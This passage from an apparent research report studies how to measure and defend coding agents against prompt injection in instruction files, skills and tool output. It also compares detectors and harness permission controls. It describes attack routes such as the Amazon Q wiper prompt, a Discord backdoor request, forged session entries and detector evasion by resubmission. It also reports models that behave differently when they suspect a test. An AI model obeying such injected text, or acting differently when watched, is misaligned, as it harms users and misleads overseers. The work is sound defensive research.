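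A study that compares many wordings needs a stricter significance threshold, because on average one in 20 useless changes will pass a 5% test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes standard corrections for this.

### Why 150 runs can be ten tasks

Agents behave differently from run to run, so each version of a project needs several runs. But 15 runs of one task share a repository, a request and an added line, so they can't be counted as 15 independent tasks. If something about the added line makes the agent suspicious, it will probably affect all 15 runs.

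In CARI, Sonnet's benign compliance rate of 60.7% under the detailed policy comes from 150 runs on only ten tasks. Sonnet complied every time on three of the tasks and never on two. The standard error is about 4 points if the runs are treated as independent, but about 12 points under Miller's formula for clustered data, which allows for similar results within a task. The larger figure is the right one for predicting how Sonnet would treat other legitimate requests, though with so few tasks it may still be too small.

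If every task has K runs, the variance of the average score over n tasks is

(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of tasks always halves it. A researcher who can afford 1,000 runs would therefore learn more from 250 repositories with four runs each than from ten repositories with 100 each.

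Repeated runs still help identify agents that are safe only some of the time. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend reporting the worst case and the frequency of serious failures alongside the average. For the backup line, researchers could report the share of repositories in which the agent uploaded files at least once in four runs.

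### Paraphrases and attackers who adapt

A developer who tunes an agent's system prompt on the test lines may produce a prompt that works only on those lines. The researchers should therefore keep some paraphrases hidden until the agent is final. They should also hold back whole repositories and kinds of action, because a reworded line about backups tests little that is new if the agent was tuned on other lines about backups.

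Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable once people publish its contents or train models on them. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a fixed set of tasks for comparisons over time with a set that researchers regularly update. They also recommend canaries, which are random values hidden where an agent doing the task as intended has no reason to look. An agent that reproduces one has probably accessed the answers or the scoring code, so its score can't be trusted.

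Unlike a set of hidden paraphrases, an adaptive attacker revises an attack after seeing how the agent or its defence reacts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

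One of the 12, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after untrusted text, much as RUP does. On a benchmark of office-style tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching, but an automated search for better attacks raised that to more than 95%. TAB's distractors never changed in response to the defence, so RUP may do worse against an attacker who revises failed attacks.

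People are still useful for finding attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The researchers also checked the attacks by hand, because an automated search can find attacks that fool the scoring system without actually working.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but how well they resist depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used 16 cooperating agents to search for text that would make a model perform a random, harmless action unrelated to the user's request. When the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least 99 of 100 scenarios. When the attackers also ran on Argon, it withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios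 and the full budget of up to 320 attempts in 66%. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, withstood the full attack in 1% of scenarios.

These tests placed the attack in a tool's output, where the model should have ignored every instruction. They also left out Google's defences outside the model. The figures therefore don't predict how Argon would treat an AGENTS.md, but they show that a resistance rate means little unless it is reported with the attacker's model and number of attempts.

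One success in 320 attempts may also be luck. If an agent had a 1% chance of obeying on each attempt, the attacker would succeed at least once in 96% of 320-attempt searches. The researchers should rerun each successful line in fresh sessions to find out how often it works. A line that works 1% of the time is still useful to an attacker who puts it in a repository that thousands of agents open.

Adaptive attacks can't replace the matched pairs, because an attacker who rewrites a line destroys the match in tone and length. Researchers should run both tests on the same agent with the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could report a low attack success rate from a cautious configuration and a high benign compliance rate from a permissive one.

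### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave better because it suspects it is being tested. If that suspicion makes it refuse every unusual line, the attack success rate and the benign compliance rate will both be lower than in real use.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But an obviously dangerous task could cause both the suspicion and the caution, and the paper finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its behaviour in different directions for different models, and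 another in which adding or removing statements about a test in the model's reasoning had little effect on its answers.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Real repositories with believable names and working histories would remove many of the clues that a project is a test. The researchers could measure the effect of the remaining clues by adding obvious signs of a test to a randomly chosen half of the projects and comparing J between the halves. Discarding the runs in which an agent mentions a test would be a mistake. A malicious line can itself make an agent suspect a test, so this would mostly remove runs in which the agent had noticed something wrong.

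### Which agent the result describes

Each result applies to a specific combination of model and harness, as Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Codex and OpenCode showed. Fu and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 94.8% of runs in a simple research harness, compared with 61.3% in Codex and 58.7% in Claude Code. The first figure averages five models, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the harness.

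To separate the model's influence from the harness's, researchers could run the same two models in each of two harnesses, with identical files and permissions. They would need repeated runs here as well. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations accounted for only 39.4% of the variation in scores across three tasks, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

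The report should give the model and harness versions, the permission settings, and whether the harness loads the instruction file automatically. A vendor can change any of these in an update, so a score from March may not apply to the product developers use in June.

### What "reliably" could require

An agent that never obeys a malicious line in a test could still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n (the "rule of three").

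For the four models that carried out none of the 43 attacks in the GitHub replay, the rule gives an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, or about 9% if the 11 copies of one attack count only once. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. One failure in those 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Running one attack 300 times would bound the failure rate only for that attack.

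The acceptable failure rate depends on how often agents encounter malicious lines and how much damage one successful attack can do. If a company's agents read 1,000 such lines a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about ten successful attacks and a 0.1% rate about one. The company might accept ten unwanted package installations in disposable test environments, but it probably wouldn't accept even one stolen credential that gives access to customer data.

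A reasonable minimum standard for reliability would be a failure rate below 1% on malicious lines and a refusal rate below 1% on genuine ones, which would put J above 0.98. Zero failures in 300 independent tests of each kind would support both bounds, but only if the scoring is nearly perfect. A judge model that wrongly scores 5% of failed attacks as successes would record about 15 failures in 300 tests of a flawless agent.

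The bound also covers only lines like those in the test. An attacker can look for a different kind, so anyone claiming reliability should report how many attempts an adaptive attacker made, with which model, and how often the attacker's best line worked in fresh runs.

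## Can evidence outside the text identify a genuine instruction?

If an attacker copies the maintainers' wording, the agent needs information beyond the wording to tell the attacker's lines from the maintainers'. A harness could look up who wrote or approved each line, and a detector could screen files before any agent reads them. The harness could also limit what the agent can do, so that obeying a malicious line causes less harm.

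Limits on agents' actions have the best results so far. They cut successful attacks from 63% of runs to 4% in one 2026 study and from 99% to 11% in another. Neither study tested whether agents could still carry out the maintainers' own standing instructions.

### Who wrote the line

Git, the software that records a project's history, can show which commit (a saved set of changes) last altered each line of a file. A harness could find that commit for every line of AGENTS.md, check its author against a list of maintainers and pass the result to the model. This would supply the privilege numbers that a many-tier hierarchy needs.

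The author name on a Git commit proves little on its own, because anyone can enter any name and email address. A signed commit is better evidence, since only someone with the private key can make a valid signature. But when a maintainer merges a pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the resulting commit with its own key. That signature shows that someone with permission merged the change, not who wrote it. Git also credits a line to whoever changed it last, so a maintainer who reindents an outsider's line becomes its recorded author.

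A project can require approval from named people, called code owners, before anyone changes AGENTS.md. This keeps out a line written by an outsider unless an owner approves it by mistake. If that happens, every record will indicate that the line is genuine. It will even meet the definition of genuine guidance, because someone entitled to direct agents approved it. Provenance can't show whether that person understood what the line would do. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that such mistakes are more likely with long skill files that refer to other files.

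A stolen credential can let an attacker bypass review. In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud company AWS. The prompt instructed the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS (2025) reported that the attacker used an access token to commit the change to the project's public repository, and that a release then included it automatically. A syntax error prevented the change from running.

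The attacker gave a different account of how it happened. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker claimed to have simply submitted a pull request. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the attacker also claimed to have received administrator credentials afterwards. But CyberInsider reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury found no trace of the pull request in GitHub's event logs. In either account, the attacker had valid credentials when committing the prompt, so checking the committer's permissions would not have blocked it.

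The table shows which checks could expose each route into an instruction file.

| How the line gets in | What could expose it | What defeats the check |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's pull request | Code-owner review | An owner approves the line |
| A contributor's version, opened before approval | Comparison with the approved file | The harness loads the working copy without comparing |
| A maintainer's stolen account | A signature or a second approval | The attacker also has the key, or can override the approval rule |
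| A dependency that writes the file | The file's missing commit history | The harness doesn't check the history, and the developer already trusts the folder |
| A stranger's repository | A folder trust prompt | The developer accepts the prompt to start work |
| A shared skill | The publisher's signature | The publisher is the attacker |

A folder trust prompt covers a whole folder and usually appears only once. It can't show the developer which line of AGENTS.md is malicious, and the developer's answer may still apply after someone changes the file.

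Skill signing is mostly at the proposal stage. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol that verifies the distributor's signature when an agent installs a skill. This could catch a skill altered after publication, but not a malicious skill signed by a dishonest publisher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that nothing verifies whether a skill's instructions match its description.

An employer can instead rely on the file's location. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can load an organisation-wide file from a system folder, and a "managed-only" setting leaves out project, local and user instruction files at launch. Contributors to a repository normally can't write to that system folder. The setting keeps any malicious lines they add to the project's file out of the agent's starting context, but it also excludes everything the maintainers wrote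 there.

A good record of where text came from can correct large errors. Nakibly and Babo compared hidden text on GitHub with every version of the projects' issue and pull request templates since August 2025. Of 13,141 items that a model had classified as aimed at AI agents, 60% consisted entirely of template text. GitHub had inserted this text automatically, so a reader who saw only the item would have attributed the text to the person who opened it.

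They also found a case in which the account that opened an issue did not belong to the person who wrote its instructions. The owner of a small Discord game bot had a coding agent implement feature requests, which the bot filed as GitHub issues on behalf of its users. One user's request contained a backdoor that would award that user a million points. Checking the issue's author would have identified the project's own bot rather than the user.

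If an agent follows only lines with a good record, then

J = P(good record | genuine) − P(good record | injected).

If 95% of genuine lines and 20% of injected ones have a good record, J, the difference between them, is 0.75. Attackers can lower J by stealing accounts or getting more pull requests approved. Neither percentage appears to be known for real instruction files.

The record also has to be stored where an attacker can't write to it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, added a forged entry to saved sessions in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When they resumed the sessions, each product presented the entry to the model as a user message in all eight runs. An attacker would need write access to the session file, which malware in a dependency could have.

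### Screening skills before anyone installs them

Skill hubs, the websites where people publish skills, often run automatic detectors. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that hubs use and two that no hub had adopted. The paper's November results cover 886 malicious and 591 benign skills.

The table shows each detector's results with the model that gave it the highest F₁ score, a common summary of accuracy. A detector's J is the share of malicious skills it blocks minus the share of benign skills it blocks.

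| Detector | Used by a hub | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked | J, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | No | 93.0% | 6.3% | 86.7 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 86.1% | 8.5% | 77.6 |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | Yes | 95.1% | 17.8% | 77.3 |
| skillspector, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 94.2% | 22.2% | 72.0 |
| skillscan-security, fixed rules | No | 85.1% | 50.4% | 34.7 |
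| ClawHub-Mod, fixed rules | Yes | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4 |

The detectors had trouble with dual-use actions. Access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms. One detector blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent an API key to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify their users.

In 151 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter identified the malicious content but still allowed the skill, most often because the skill contained no executable code. That is a poor reason when the attack is a written instruction to the agent.

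The high hit rates may not carry over to new attacks. On a separate benchmark, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of 109 of 154 malicious skills. The researchers' improved prompt didn't help Qwen3.6 there, although it helped the other two models they tried.

Verdicts also varied between runs. Across three runs with Qwen3.6, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict for 64.3% of the skills in one collection from public hubs. An attacker could exploit this by resubmitting a rejected skill, or by privately testing versions of it with the open-source detector until one passed.

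### When almost every alarm is false

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how rare attacks are. If π is the share of items that are malicious, h the detector's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, that share is

hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. In 3.3 million items, it would raise on average 0.9 true alarms and about 33,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 37,000 would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3.7 million harmless items.

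The one-in-3.3-million rate comes from hidden text in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. Attacks could be more or less common in instruction files. If one line in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 12 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Skills fall between these two examples. Yang, Ying and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At skill-vetter's rates from the table, screening them all would produce about 146 true alarms and 6,200 false ones, so one alarm in 43 would be true. When the researchers rechecked the 157 skills, they judged only 95 to be clearly malicious, which would reduce the share of true alarms to one in 71.

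A detector can still help people decide what to check. Nakibly and Babo started with 142.7 million items and kept the 4.9 million that contained hidden text. Two rounds of model classification and the template comparison then reduced these to 5,251, few enough for people to review. Hidden text was a useful first filter because most items have none. But an attacker's line in AGENTS.md can be in plain view, where this filter would miss it.

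Projects could also remove hidden comments before an agent reads an issue. This stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay. But two-thirds of the hidden text for AI agents that they found consisted of markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Removing all hidden comments would delete these markers too, much as SIC removed useful cues in TAB.

### Fixing permissions before reading the file

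CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues presented at a workshop in October 2026, ties permissions to the developer's request at the start of a session, before the agent has read anything in the repository. It doesn't try to recognise malicious text.

A separate model call receives only the request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into permissions and stores them where the agent can't change them. Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the details, such as whether a file is in the source folder. The harness allows a call to tool t with details a only if the agent holds a permission for which

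e = eff(t) and φ(a) is true,

where eff(t) is the kind of action the tool performs. A line in AGENTS.md can claim that the user has approved an upload, but the claim doesn't affect this check.

CapScope also gives different permissions to different agents in the same session. Suppose one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. A poisoned test prints a message that a signing key has changed and should be replaced in the source code. The agent running the tests reads this message but can't write files, so the harness blocks the edit even if the agent believes the message.

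Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs with Qwen3.5-Flash in May 2026. They put malicious instructions in five places, including AGENTS.md, and ran each combination three times.

| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
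| One set for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The model was still easy to mislead. It attempted the malicious action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness blocked every attempt in 31 of those 34.

CapScope let through three of the 15 attacks that came through AGENTS.md and none that came by other routes. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the next agent receives. The original limits still apply, but an attack can succeed within them.

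Agents completed four fewer repairs with CapScope than with full access. In two of the seven CapScope failures, the initial prediction had left out a write permission the repair needed. In three others, the tests passed but the session had reached its time limit. The mean time more than doubled, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions.

Repairs don't fully measure lost utility because they didn't depend on any standing instructions. Suppose AGENTS.md contains the maintainers' line about uploading a backup, and a developer asks only for a bug fix. CapScope sets the permissions without reading AGENTS.md, so it would probably not allow the upload. It would block the maintainers' backup along with the attacker's, and J for the two lines would be 0. The developer could approve an extra permission, but would then have to judge whether the line is genuine. The tests had this option switched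 off.

### Checking each system call

A harness that checks only tool calls can miss what a tool does in the background. AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel, 2026) therefore checks system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It intercepts each call before it takes effect.

AgentBouncer first checks for an earlier decision or a matching rule in a list of 60 routine permissions. If it finds neither, a separate model judges whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it. This model receives the developer's request, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the output of earlier tools. It may allow a change to the terminal's start-up file if the developer asked for a new search path, but refuse it if the developer asked for an updated README.

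In November 2026, Joos and Pradel reported tests with mini-swe-agent and GPT-5.6 Luna, which also acted as the judge. They combined 85 harmful goals with four attack methods to make 340 attacks. In the "no judge" row, AgentBouncer refused everything its fixed rules didn't allow.

| Set-up | Attack succeeded | Task completed, no attack present |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
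| AgentBouncer, no judge | 0.00% | 8.24% |

AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of benign tool calls to fail. It added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task, increasing the time by 79% and the cost by 38%.

None of the attacks used an instruction file. Some put the malicious instruction in the developer's request, while others used a malicious tool or a test that ran harmful code. Many of the successful attacks were single steps that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a potentially sensitive file.

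AgentBouncer might also block a genuine backup. In one group of attacks, it refused every attempt to send a configuration file to an unfamiliar server. During a bug fix, it could treat the maintainers' backup server as unfamiliar too, unless someone had added that server to the permitted list.

### Where the safeguard belongs

Li and colleagues argue that a security control has to be outside the model. They apply three criteria from a 1972 report by James Anderson: nothing can bypass the control, the program it controls can't alter it, and people can verify that it works. In their view, system prompt rules and Spotlighting fail all three because the model reads the rules and the attack in the same input. On this view, an agent doesn't have to tell genuine and malicious lines apart if the harness can prevent the harm.

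In their tests, existing products did not yet meet this standard. Gemini CLI 0.62.0's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell did not. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the agent used the shell to write outside the folder in all five runs, including four in which the file tool had first blocked it. Subagents could write outside the folder whenever their parent agent could, whereas CapScope can give subagents narrower permissions than their parent.

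One argument for keeping judgement in the model is that an agent can do harm through code it is allowed to write. When an agent writes a file, CapScope checks the file's location but not its new contents. It therefore gives the same result for a correct repair and a repair with a backdoor, so J for the two edits is 0. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can misuse permissions the agent legitimately holds. Joos and Pradel leave poor code changes out of scope unless the changes directly cause harm. They also note that code that runs later, such as in an automated build, may not look unsafe when the agent writes it.

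Several attacks already need no unusual permissions. The Discord request asked for a backdoor in ordinary program code, and *Bad Memory* included a rule to write code that would later print an SSH key. The memory files that discouraged input checks also needed none, although they had no measurable effect on security.

Supporters of outside controls could respond by proposing to check the code as well. A list of approved packages would stop many of PackHallu's imports, and limits on the finished program could keep it from reading an SSH key. These controls work when someone can state the forbidden result in advance. A fixed rule for a missing input check is much harder to write, because whether the omission is a flaw depends on the rest of the program.

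AgentBouncer's results also weaken the claim that a harness can do without judgement. Its fixed rules stopped every attack, but agents completed hardly any tasks until a model judged the remaining system calls. That judge is better protected than the agent because it doesn't read the repository's files or tool outputs directly, but it isn't fully isolated. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time when the developer's request contained malicious text, compared with 7.06% otherwise.

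For the backup line, the safeguard belongs in the harness. An administrator could keep a list of approved servers outside the repository, and the harness could allow uploads only to those servers. The maintainers' backup would go through and an upload to the attacker's server would fail, even if both lines sounded the same. But an attacker who finds uploads blocked can instead ask for subtly worse code, which the agent or a reviewer would have to recognise.
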